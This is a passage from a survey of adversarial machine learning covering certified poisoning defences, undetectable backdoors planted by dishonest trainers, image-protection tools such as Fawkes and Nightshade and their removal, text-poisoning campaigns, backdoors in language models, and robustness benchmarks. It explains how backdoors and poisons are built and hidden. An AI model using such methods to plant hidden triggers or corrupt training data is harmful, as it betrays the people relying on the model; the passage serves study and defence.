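*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool the model without poisoning. Voting offers no certificate against evasion, since one small change to a test input can affect all k votes. It also fails against Fowl's attack, which slightly alters every training image and so reaches every part of the training set, but adversarial training's guarantee does cover that case.

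### Solving the poisoner's problem exactly

These methods may fail to certify a prediction that no attack could change. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) avoided this failure for very small models in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*. They wrote the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test predictions as one optimisation problem, with yes-or-no variables for decisions such as whether the attacker alters a given example. A solver then searches for the most damaging attack. If it finishes, it has found that attack and proved that no other does more damage.

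The model was a single linear layer, and the training sets had 80, 100 and 320 examples. On the set of 100, a synthetic task with two interlocking half-moons, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when fewer than six labels were changed. For six or more, it still gave a valid upper limit on the damage, though that limit may have been pessimistic. Earlier methods that work with standard training certified 0% accuracy on these problems.

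Each certificate applies to one set of starting parameters and one order of the training data, and assumes that the attacker knows both. The method is a long way from certifying an image classifier, but it can show what optimal poisons look like. On a medical dataset, an attacker who could slightly shift 50 of the 320 target values did the most damage by making the training loss swing up and down, so the model never settled.

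### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The certificates against poisoning all assume an honest trainer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues studied what happens when a customer hires a dishonest one in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

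The first construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message but anyone can check the signature. The firm adds a routine to the classifier that treats some of the digits in an application as a signature on the rest of it. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the classifier. Practically no ordinary application contains a valid signature. If secure signatures exist, no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) Seeing other people's signed applications doesn't help anyone forge a new one.

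A customer who studies the network's parameters might still notice the extra routine. The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed. The firm draws these weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then reverses the sign of every hidden feature, which reverses the network's answer. Telling these weights from ordinary ones would mean solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are too hard even for quantum computers. The firm can still run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, because it only has to tamper with the random numbers.

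This second backdoor has practical weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get the key. In most neural networks, training changes every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the hidden pattern would survive that. The signature backdoor is more durable, because they proved that a firm can rewrite any network so that further gradient training doesn't change it.

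Undetectable backdoors make measurements of robustness unreliable. Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust classifiers, and a dishonest trainer adds an undetectable backdoor to one of them. Every input to that classifier then has a nearby adversarial example that only the trainer can find. A team that ran every efficient attack on both classifiers would measure the same robust accuracy, although the backdoored classifier's true robust accuracy is zero against anyone with the backdoor key. No efficient, general method for certifying finished networks could certify the honest classifier but not the backdoored one, because it would then detect a backdoor that is undetectable by assumption.

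Randomized smoothing is consistent with this result because its certificate applies to the new classifier g that the customer builds from the suspect classifier f. The certificate holds even if f is malicious, but the firm may use triggers larger than the certified radius. The 2022 paper proposes smoothing as a partial remedy and notes this limit. Another remedy is to have the firm prove that it ran the agreed training algorithm with random numbers it did not choose. This is much more work than ordinary training, and it doesn't help a customer who relies on the firm to design the training.

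### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes defences that clean a model without looking for a backdoor, and compares them to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The method comes from 1980s work on correcting faulty programs. For example, suppose a program adds numbers, wrapping round at some maximum, and gets 15% of sums wrong. To find x + y, a user can pick a random number u, ask for x + u and y − u, and then ask for the sum of the two answers. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result. A mistake planted at x + y no longer matters, because the user hardly ever asks for that sum directly.

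Suppose a model predicts a quantity and the true answers are close to a linear function of the input. The defender wants the true answer at x\*, but the attacker may have corrupted the model's answer there. The defender therefore picks two other points on a line through x\*. If the model answers 10 at a distance of 2 and 13 at a distance of 3, the answer at x\* should be 4. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the results. Each point, taken by itself, is as random as an ordinary input, so a model that is accurate on average must be right at most of them.

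Smoothing lacks this property because it queries the classifier only at points near x\*. A dishonest trainer can corrupt that whole neighbourhood with almost no effect on average accuracy. The smoothed classifier would then be consistently wrong there but still have its certificate.

The proofs require strong assumptions about the task. The true labels must be close to linear functions, polynomials or certain simple yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees, and the distribution of inputs must be known. The basic linear method also magnifies errors, so with 100 input features, the model's usual error must be about 2,000 times smaller than the error the defender will accept. Nobody has shown that photographs meet conditions like these.

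Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, replied differently, by restricting how the attacker can plant a backdoor. If the attacker can plant a trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned training data, the victim's training procedure has to learn that rule from examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. A rule that no efficient learner can learn therefore also fails as a poison. The 2022 backdoors avoid this argument because the dishonest trainer writes them directly into the network or its random numbers.

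Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, the backdoor responded if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed this rule on 86% to 94% of new inputs, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Under a hard rule, which used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides did no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

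This helps defenders, but they first need examples of triggered inputs, which an attacker can make very hard to get. The proof also assumes that the poisoned inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs used in the later attack. It therefore seems not to cover clean-label backdoors such as Turner's, which alter the training images in ways the later inputs don't share.

### Watermarks, defences and attacks that work on everyone

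A company can plant a backdoor in its own model as a watermark, to prove that somebody has copied the model. It keeps a secret set of inputs on which the model makes unusual mistakes, and checks whether a suspect model makes them too. A defence that removed every such mistake would also remove the watermark. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Grzegorz Głuch and three co-authors studied this conflict without limiting how much an attacker can change an input. The attacker must instead produce inputs that an efficient test can't tell from ordinary ones.

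They proved that every classification task has at least one of three things:

- **A watermark.** The owner can train an accurate model and find ordinary-looking inputs that someone who copies it will get wrong. A person with enough computing power to train a separate model can get them right.
- **An adversarial defence.** A defender can train an accurate model that, on any set of inputs an attacker sends, either makes few mistakes or detects the attack. It raises no alarm on ordinary inputs.
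- **A transferable attack.** An attacker can find ordinary-looking inputs that defeat every model a defender could train with the available computing power.

Roughly speaking, if no model can be defended, the attacker can always find inputs that look ordinary but cause errors. These inputs serve as a watermark if a separately trained model handles them correctly, and as a transferable attack if they cause errors in that model too.

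Głuch's team built an example of the third possibility using fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. The example is surprising because one would expect harder questions to be easier to spot. The team also proved that any task with a transferable attack must be hard enough to serve as a basis for cryptography.

The defender may need far more computing power than the attacker, but whenever the framework allows a defence, a computing budget of about T² is enough to build one against an attacker with a budget of T. The three possibilities can also overlap. For tasks whose labelling rules come from a family of limited complexity, a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power. Some of those tasks also allow a watermark that resists fast attackers, so owners don't always have to choose between watermarking a model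 and defending it.

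## 2020 to 2026: hidden changes that protect pictures from AI training

A company that plants a backdoor in its own model as a watermark is using an attack to protect its property. Since 2020, people have used poisoning in a similar way to protect their photographs or paintings from developers who train models on them without permission. They alter the pictures before posting them, so that a model trained on them will fail. A "robust" model in this setting is one that learns from the altered pictures anyway, so better defences against poisoning can leave these people less protected.

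### Cloaks for faces

Early in 2020 the New York Times reported that a company called Clearview AI had collected more than 3 billion photographs from the web and trained a face recognition model on them. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, answered with a tool that adds a faint change, or "cloak", to a person's photographs before they go online. For each photograph x, the tool takes a photograph x_T of a very different-looking person and solves

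choose δ to minimise the distance between h(x + δ) and h(x_T), with δ too small for people to notice

h(x) stands for the features that a face recognition network computes from the picture. In the paper's illustration, the user is the actress Gwyneth Paltrow and the other person is the actor Patrick Dempsey. A model trained on the cloaked photographs learns to connect Paltrow's name with features like Dempsey's. When a street camera later takes an uncloaked picture of her, its features are far from those of the cloaked photographs, and the model gives it somebody else's name. Dempsey does not have to be in the tracker's database for this to work.

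Shafahi's "Poison Frogs!" attack used almost the same calculation, but it only had to make a network fail on one chosen photograph, while a cloak has to work for every future photograph of a person. This is possible because the user controls most of the training pictures labelled with their name, whereas Shafahi's attacker added a few poisoned images to a large clean dataset.

In tests by Shan and colleagues, models trained on cloaked photographs failed to recognise the user at least 95% of the time. The team also uploaded cloaked photographs of themselves to services run by Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, and none then recognised them in ordinary pictures. The protection depends on the tracker having few unaltered photographs, but friends, employers and newspapers also post pictures. When half of the training photographs were unaltered, the team kept protection above 80% only by adding a fake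 second identity.

### Leaving the network nothing to learn

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, tried to make pictures useless for training of any kind. An evader changes a picture to raise the loss. Their method lowers it:

choose the parameters θ and all the changes δ to minimise the average of L(f_θ(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255

The method trains a network for a few steps, adjusts the pictures to lower that network's loss, and repeats until the network makes almost no mistakes on them. The adjustment is projected gradient descent with the direction reversed.

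A picture with a low loss teaches a network very little. With the usual loss function, a training example pushes up the score of its correct label with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that label. At p = 10% the push is 0.9, but at p = 99.9% it is 0.001. If a network can predict the label from the added pattern, p soon becomes high, and the network then learns little about what the picture shows.

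On CIFAR-10, this reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on normal test images from 94.77% to 19.93%. On 100 classes of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 60.42% to 12.20%. Adding one shared pattern to all the pictures in a class reduced accuracy even more, though Huang and colleagues warn that a developer may find a shared pattern more easily.

Huang's team also reported that changes that raise the loss, made separately for each picture, could not stop a network from learning. Fowl and colleagues soon made loss-raising changes that could, probably because they computed them with many more gradient steps than the 20 that Huang's team had used. Fowl's team also compared the two methods on faces, again at 8/255. A recognition model identified people protected by the loss-raising changes 8% of the time, half as often as people protected by unlearnable examples.

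A model can still learn from unlearnable examples through adversarial training, because the simulated attacker raises the loss again. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) therefore proposes changes to the pictures that keep the loss low even against that attacker.

### Glaze and Nightshade

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion produce a picture from a written prompt, after training on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web. Anyone with a copy can then train it a little further, often on 10 to 20 works by one artist, until it imitates that artist's style. In March 2023, the Chicago group behind Fawkes released Glaze, a tool to prevent this imitation. According to its website, Glaze makes small changes to a picture that lead a model to treat it as if it were in a very different style. A realistic charcoal portrait might look the same to people, while a model treats it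 as an abstract painting in the style of Jackson Pollock. A generator trained on such portraits then produces something abstract when a user asks for the artist's style.

The changes show most on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. In the University of Chicago's *UChicago Scientists Develop New Tool to Protect Artists from AI Mimicry*, the developers say that larger changes protect better, and that quite a few artists chose the highest level. Artists can choose it because the changes are hidden only to keep the picture looking good to its audience, not to deceive anyone.

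Glaze protects one artist against a copier who trains mostly on glazed works. It does little for a style the generator can already reproduce, such as Van Gogh's. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* reports that the artist Karla Ortiz asked Ben Zhao, one of Glaze's developers, for something more aggressive. She wanted the generator to produce bananas whenever someone typed her name.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) damages an image generator for everyone who uses it. The method starts with a photograph of a dog and an artificial picture of a cat, and changes the photograph slightly until a generator computes nearly the same features for both. The photograph still looks like a dog to a person, and its caption is still "dog". A generator trained on enough of these captioned photographs learns to draw cats when a user asks for a dog.

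A few poisoned pictures can matter in a huge dataset because each subject appears in only a small part of it. In one collection of 600 million captioned pictures, over 92% of the nouns each appeared with less than 0.04% of the images. An attack that only changed captions, such as labelling cats as dogs, needed 500 to 1,000 pictures to work. Nightshade needed about 100, and 50 were often enough to make Stable Diffusion XL draw cows instead of cars. The damage also spread to related words. With 100 poisoned pictures, Nightshade succeeded 85% of the time on the chosen word and 76% on the most closely related words, such as "puppy" for "dog", but only 5% on distant ones.

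Shan and colleagues then poisoned many subjects at once, with 100 pictures each, and measured the generator's output on prompts in general:

| Subjects poisoned | Match between picture and prompt (higher is better) | Distance from real pictures, FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Random noise in place of pictures | 0.20 | 49.4 |

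With 250 subjects poisoned, the generator did worse than a model from 2017. These results come from updating an existing generator with only 100,000 new clean pictures. Poisoning 250 subjects with 100 pictures each takes 25,000 poisoned pictures, a large share of that update. For a generator trained from scratch on a million pictures, the number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures of the subject, at about 2% of them. If that ratio held for a subject with 240,000 clean pictures, attacking it would take about 4,800 poisoned ones.

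The team also argued that Nightshade would work even if developers learned to detect it, because a developer who detects a poisoned picture will leave it out of the training set, which is what the artist wanted. Artists who only ask to be left out, for example through a notice on their website, depend on the developer's goodwill.

Fawkes had 500,000 downloads by April 2021. Zhao told the University of Chicago Magazine that Glaze reached five million in 21 months and later almost seven million. Nightshade had 250,000 in its first five days, and Longreads puts its total above two million. Download counts do not measure how many protected pictures are online, or how many of them developers have used for training.

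### The protector has to move first

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argued that cloaks fail because of the order in which the two sides act:

Evasion: the defender fixes the model, then the attacker chooses the change
Protection: the user fixes the change, then the developer chooses how to train

An evader can adapt to any defence, but the owner of a protected picture cannot alter a copy once somebody has made it, and usually never finds out whether the protection worked. The developer can keep the copy for years and try every new kind of model on it.

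Suppose each new generation of models has a one in five chance of resisting a particular cloak, independently of other generations. The chance that the cloak works against all of the next five generations is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The developer needs only one model that resists the cloak, and a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can recognise them at 30 because faces change slowly.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two versions of Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each test, they cloaked all of one celebrity's training pictures. Against an ordinary older model, the tools raised the error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%. When the developer used the publicly available tools to prepare a model, the error rate for cloaked users was no higher than for anyone else. Preparing a model this way is easier than adversarial training because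 the changes to the pictures do not adapt as the model learns. A separate detector found 99.8% of the altered pictures, with hardly any false alarms.

A developer could also wait for a newer face recognition model that the hidden changes didn't fool. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, worked only against the model it was designed to attack. The April 2021 version fooled a newer model every time, but it failed against MagFace, which other researchers had published a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace, but not a face recognition model built from OpenAI's CLIP, which appeared in the same month as LowKey. Updating Fawkes didn't restore protection. When a user had cloaked half of their pictures with the old version and half with the new one, even the model that the new version was designed to fool had an error rate of only 6%.

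These results look much worse for Fawkes than those its developers reported, partly because the two teams tested different systems. Shan's team had trained a classifier to tell users apart. Radiya-Dixit's team mainly tested systems that give each new photograph the name attached to the most similar one on file, an approach they consider closer to how large face recognition systems work. Such a system needs only one good match, so a single unaltered photograph was enough to break the protection, and most people had already posted some before the tools existed.

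The tests used tidy datasets and only one protected user at a time, which may have helped the developer. But the tests counted only the model's first guess, whereas police might accept a list of 50 candidates. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that people need laws against such systems. They also warned that a cloak can do harm, because people who trust it may post pictures they would otherwise have kept private.

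### Removing the protection

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) reported a method that recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures, never flagged an unaltered one, and removed the protection. They also tested it on Glaze. This weakens the argument that detection would not harm artists, because a developer who can remove the protection can train on the picture instead of leaving it out. In a University of Cambridge statement, Foerster said that artists should know they are still at risk, and that her team hoped to help build better tools.

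By 2026 a developer no longer needed a specialised method to remove or weaken these protections. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, found that ordinary image-editing models worked against six kinds of protection, including Mist, a tool with the same purpose as Glaze. When a generator was trained on Mist-protected Van Gogh paintings, an automatic classifier listed Van Gogh among its top three guesses for only 1.3% of the generated pictures. The figure was 74.6% when the team cleaned the paintings before training. The team also tried to design a protection for pictures of faces that would survive the cleaning, but it held for only 17% of the pictures.

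Results from Pleimling and colleagues suggest that LightShed is less general than it looked, though they did not test Glaze or Nightshade. In a study with 15 participants, pictures made from Mist-protected images that LightShed had treated were clearly worse than pictures made from unprotected ones.

Glaze's developers accept part of the criticism. On their website, they cite Radiya-Dixit's paper and say that Glaze is not a permanent solution. In 2024, after Robert Hönig and three co-authors had broken an earlier version, the developers gave a fuller reply. They said that the attack also destroyed fine detail, especially in faces and textured art, and released an update that resisted it better. They compared Glaze to spam filters and antivirus programs, which are useful although attackers sometimes get past them, and said that artists would re-glaze their pictures when necessary. The reply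 predates LightShed, which is also missing from the website's list of known attacks.

The comparison with spam filters is only partly right, because yesterday's messages no longer matter much when a filter is updated, while pictures that someone has already collected still do. An updated Glaze protects new pictures and new copies of old ones, but not the copies already collected. It can still be worth using for an artist who mainly wants to stop amateurs from imitating this year's work, because it makes imitation harder for a while. Temporary protection is worth much less for a face, which needs protection for decades.

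### Poisoned text in 2026

In January 2026 a project called Poison Fountain began to offer website owners links to a nearly endless supply of bad training data. The owners hide the links in their pages, where programs that collect text for AI companies will find them. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs, and that the project's members reportedly work for large American AI companies. Artists use Nightshade to make developers ask permission, but Poison Fountain's stated aim is to damage AI systems, which its members regard as a threat to humanity. Red Hot Cyber adds that the members do not expect regulation to work.

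Its effect is unknown. Landymore could not tell how many sites would take part, or whether companies would easily filter the code out. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners have planted a backdoor in language models with as few as 250 documents, but making a model worse in general is a different goal. In Fowl's experiments on images, a small share of clean data undid most of that kind of damage, but it is not known whether the same holds for code.

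Other campaigns spread false stories. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers, and reports that such campaigns once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on his own website and named himself the best competitor among journalists. Leading chatbots repeated this within 24 hours.

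That is too fast for the article to have gone through a normal training run. The chatbots more likely found it by searching the web while answering, in which case the journalist altered an input to a finished model. The same probably applies to the rabies story. These cases show that AI search tools repeat false claims from the web, but they are poor evidence that anyone has damaged a model through its training data. In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) gives the similar example of Google's AI summaries describing a cat in a top hat as a Cantonese speaker. He finds such manipulation easy to demonstrate but hard to regard as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

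None of these campaigns depends on a change too small to notice. A programmer who read Poison Fountain's code could find the bugs, and anyone could check whether the hot-dog championship took place. This text only has to get past automatic filters, because companies collect far more text than people could read.

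## 2021 to 2026: how robust image classifiers have become

By 2020 researchers had broken thirty published defences against evasion, usually with an attack built for each one. That work is slow, and its scores can't be compared because one team may try harder than another. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein created AutoAttack, a fixed test that runs four attacks that need no tuning. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and found a lower robust accuracy for all but one, often by more than 10 points.

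The four attacks tend to fail for different reasons:

- A version of projected gradient descent (PGD) raises the usual loss and adjusts its own step size.
- Another version aims at particular wrong labels and uses a loss built from ratios between the network's raw scores. Making all the scores 100 times larger leaves the ratios unchanged, so the effect that had protected defensive distillation gives no protection here.
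- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
- Square Attack alters random square patches and keeps the alterations that help. It needs only the network's outputs, so a useless gradient doesn't hinder it.

In AutoAttack, an image counts toward a network's robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its variety of attacks, its fixed settings and its automatic checks that each attack has run long enough.

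*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, made AutoAttack the basis of a public leaderboard. Tramèr's team had concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, so RobustBench accepts only classifiers that have usable gradients, use no randomness, and don't solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. Designs that break these rules often make attacks harder to run without making the network more robust. RobustBench also invites people to submit stronger attacks, to get the best estimate of each model's robustness and not just its AutoAttack score. This is a sensible precaution, since Talluri mentions a later attack that did more damage than AutoAttack to 16 of 20 defended models.

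### Scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The leaderboard uses a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. These entries show how the scores have risen:

| Test | Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training, 2019 | 87.03% | 49.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training with extra images, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
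| CIFAR-10 | Larger network and extra images, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic images, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | Leader, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial training, 2019 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| ImageNet | Leader, 2024 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy rose by about 6 points between 2019 and October 2020, and by about 8 more by 2024. Much of the later progress came from training on artificial images generated by diffusion models. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues measured how much these images help in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They tested a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, under a 40-step PGD attack. It classified 57% of test images correctly when trained only on CIFAR-10's own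 images, and 74% when nine out of ten training images were artificial.

After much longer training, a larger network of this type reached 74.97% under AutoAttack, higher than any entry in RobustBench's table. The highest published ImageNet score, 71.0%, is also missing from the table. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached it in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* by training a billion-parameter network on about a billion captioned web images. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on shrunken pictures with a one-step attack, then finished with a short period on full-size pictures with a three-step attack. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports further gains on both datasets from training with a diffusion model's internal features as well as the pictures it generates.

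One apparent record shows why RobustBench wants more than AutoAttack scores. A method called MeanSparse takes a network that has already had adversarial training and suppresses small variations in its features. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists MeanSparse networks as the most robust on both datasets, with 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. RobustBench lists the same networks at 73.10% and 58.92%. Bunzel used the AutoAttack scores, while RobustBench probably used results from a stronger attack. The lower figures are slightly worse than those for networks of the same designs without MeanSparse, so the method seems to have weakened AutoAttack without making the networks more robust. (Some figure captions in *VanillaBench* give much lower ranges, such as 27% to 64% for CIFAR-10. They contradict its own text and are presumably mistakes.)

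A high score is also weak evidence that a classifier can handle other changes to an image. When Croce and colleagues added heavy fog to CIFAR-10 pictures, an ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, compared with 22.0% to 38.8% for three adversarially trained networks. Fog is an unfavourable example, since adversarial training helps on average across the standard set of blurs, noises and weather effects. But Talluri describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Under the worst attack for each model, the models did worse than random guessing.

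### Why a perfect score is out of reach

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, investigated whether larger networks and more data could close the remaining gap on CIFAR-10. They gave adversarial training to networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million artificial images. Then they fitted a formula to the losses. If the artificial images were as good as real ones, it would be

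L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. Its estimated value, about 0.5, corresponds to a robust accuracy of roughly 90%.

The formulas also implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the computing power used to train it. Bartoldson's team used the same computing power to train a 79-million-parameter network on more data, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. A larger training run reached 73.71%, the highest figure in RobustBench's table.

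Reaching 90% in the same way would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the 73.71% result, so the estimate is a very long extrapolation. It also assumes that training methods don't improve.

To find out why the formula levels off below 100%, the team examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that AutoAttack had made their best network misclassify. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to label the altered versions. The people were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 44% of the time. If people labeled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the formula's limit.

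The attack had changed what people saw in some of these pictures. The team called an image valid if at least two of four people labelled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network because the picture now seemed to show a different object, while the other invalid images showed nothing clear.

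These attacks are invalid because the definition of robust accuracy assumes that the original label is still correct for every image within the budget. Changing each value by 8 levels in a blurry picture of 32 by 32 pixels sometimes makes that label wrong. A classifier that labelled every picture as people do would be marked wrong on all 727 and score at most about 93%.

The problem probably grows as networks become more robust. An attacker can fool an ordinary network with changes that mean nothing to people, without altering the visible content. Most such changes don't fool a robust network, and the attacks that still work are more likely to add faint parts of another object to the image.

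The exact limit is uncertain because only three people took part, all members of the research team. They did about 25 points better on the unaltered versions, but still missed more than one in ten of those, so part of the gap below 100% comes from CIFAR-10's poor pictures rather than the attack. The 90% figure also doesn't measure how robust people are, because AutoAttack optimised the changes to fool the network, not people.

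Invalid images explain only a minority of the network's failures, since it also misclassified 1,902 altered images that the team judged valid. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises its robust accuracy to 79.49%, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

In 2018 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued that for some tasks, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Their example resembles the artificial task that Tao's team later used. In their example, the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time and the weak features together reveal the label almost every time, but an attacker can reverse only the weak ones.

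A classifier that is right 99% of the time on normal inputs must predict against the strong feature in at least four fifths of the cases where that feature is wrong. When an attacker reverses the weak features of an input whose strong feature is right, the result looks just like one of those cases with the labels swapped. The classifier then wrongly predicts against the strong feature, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. A classifier that used only the strong feature would be about 95% accurate with or without the attack.

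The argument is valid for this task, but it doesn't prove that the same is true of photographs. People recognise normal pictures and most altered ones, so high accuracy on both must be possible in principle.

To measure the practical drawbacks of robustness, Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones, all on unaltered images. The gaps below are averages in percentage points.

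| Test | Robust models | Their average accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to an ordinary model of the same or a similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

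The gap to the best ordinary model overstates how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because that model may also have a better design or more training data. Comparing similar designs is fairer, though Bunzel found an exact match for only about half of the models. Among exact matches, the average gaps range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. These gaps may understate the loss on CIFAR-10, because about a quarter of the robust models there had extra training data.

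*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) gives a more direct comparison, because its researchers trained three ImageNet networks both with and without adversarial training. The ordinarily trained versions had accuracies of 80% to 83%. RobustBench lists the adversarially trained versions at 72% to 74%, a loss of 8 or 9 points.

The best robust networks lose less accuracy on unaltered images. Wu's network classifies 95.76% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. That is better than the ordinary network in RobustBench's table, but the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5%, so Wu's network makes more than eight times as many mistakes as that classifier.

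By Mądry's 2017 figures, adversarial training reduced total errors once about 15% of inputs came from an attacker. For Wu's network, the threshold is about 5%, assuming the best ordinary classifier misclassifies every attacked input.

### What "imperceptible" can mean

Small changes to a picture can also influence people, even when they would not say it shows a different object. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people pictures for less than a tenth of a second and had them choose between two labels. Changes designed to fool many networks at once made people choose the wrong label somewhat more often. Bartoldson and colleagues note that such pictures, made with ordinary networks, fooled people only when they had little time.

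In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, although neither showed one. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more than half the time, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels. The effect was slight compared with the near-total failure of an ordinary network.

Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Guy Gaziv and colleagues in which small ℓ2 changes to ImageNet photographs fooled people. The changes fooled people more easily when they were made by attacking a robust network. Extra time didn't always help people find the correct category.

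An "imperceptible" change may mean one that people can't see, one that doesn't change the label they give the picture, or one that has no effect on them at all. A change of 2 levels may meet the first two definitions but not the third. At 8/255, people often notice the alteration, and on CIFAR-10 they sometimes give the picture a different label. "Small" is a safer word, accompanied by the budget and, if the argument depends on what people see, a test on people.

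### Do robust classifiers see as people do?

Since changes that fool robust networks often mean something to people, some researchers have suggested that adversarial training makes networks see more as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with pictures on which robust networks disagree. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and generated the pictures as follows:

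1. Choose two of the classifiers and give each a different target label, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other.
2. Have an image generator produce a batch of pictures, and measure how confident each classifier is of its own target.
3. Adjust the generator's inputs towards the most successful pictures, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.

Using a generator kept the pictures from turning into meaningless patterns. The team made 1,008 pictures from eight categories, and 60 people chose between the two target labels, giving ten judgements per picture.

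Each of the four classifiers did no better than chance on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier, matching people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better than chance even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

The coin-toss figures are less bad than they sound, because the two classifiers in each pair always gave opposite answers. Whenever one matched a person, the other did not, so their average had to be 50%. People could still have consistently agreed with one classifier, but they didn't. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a classifier that judged the pictures as people do would have matched them about 86% of the time.

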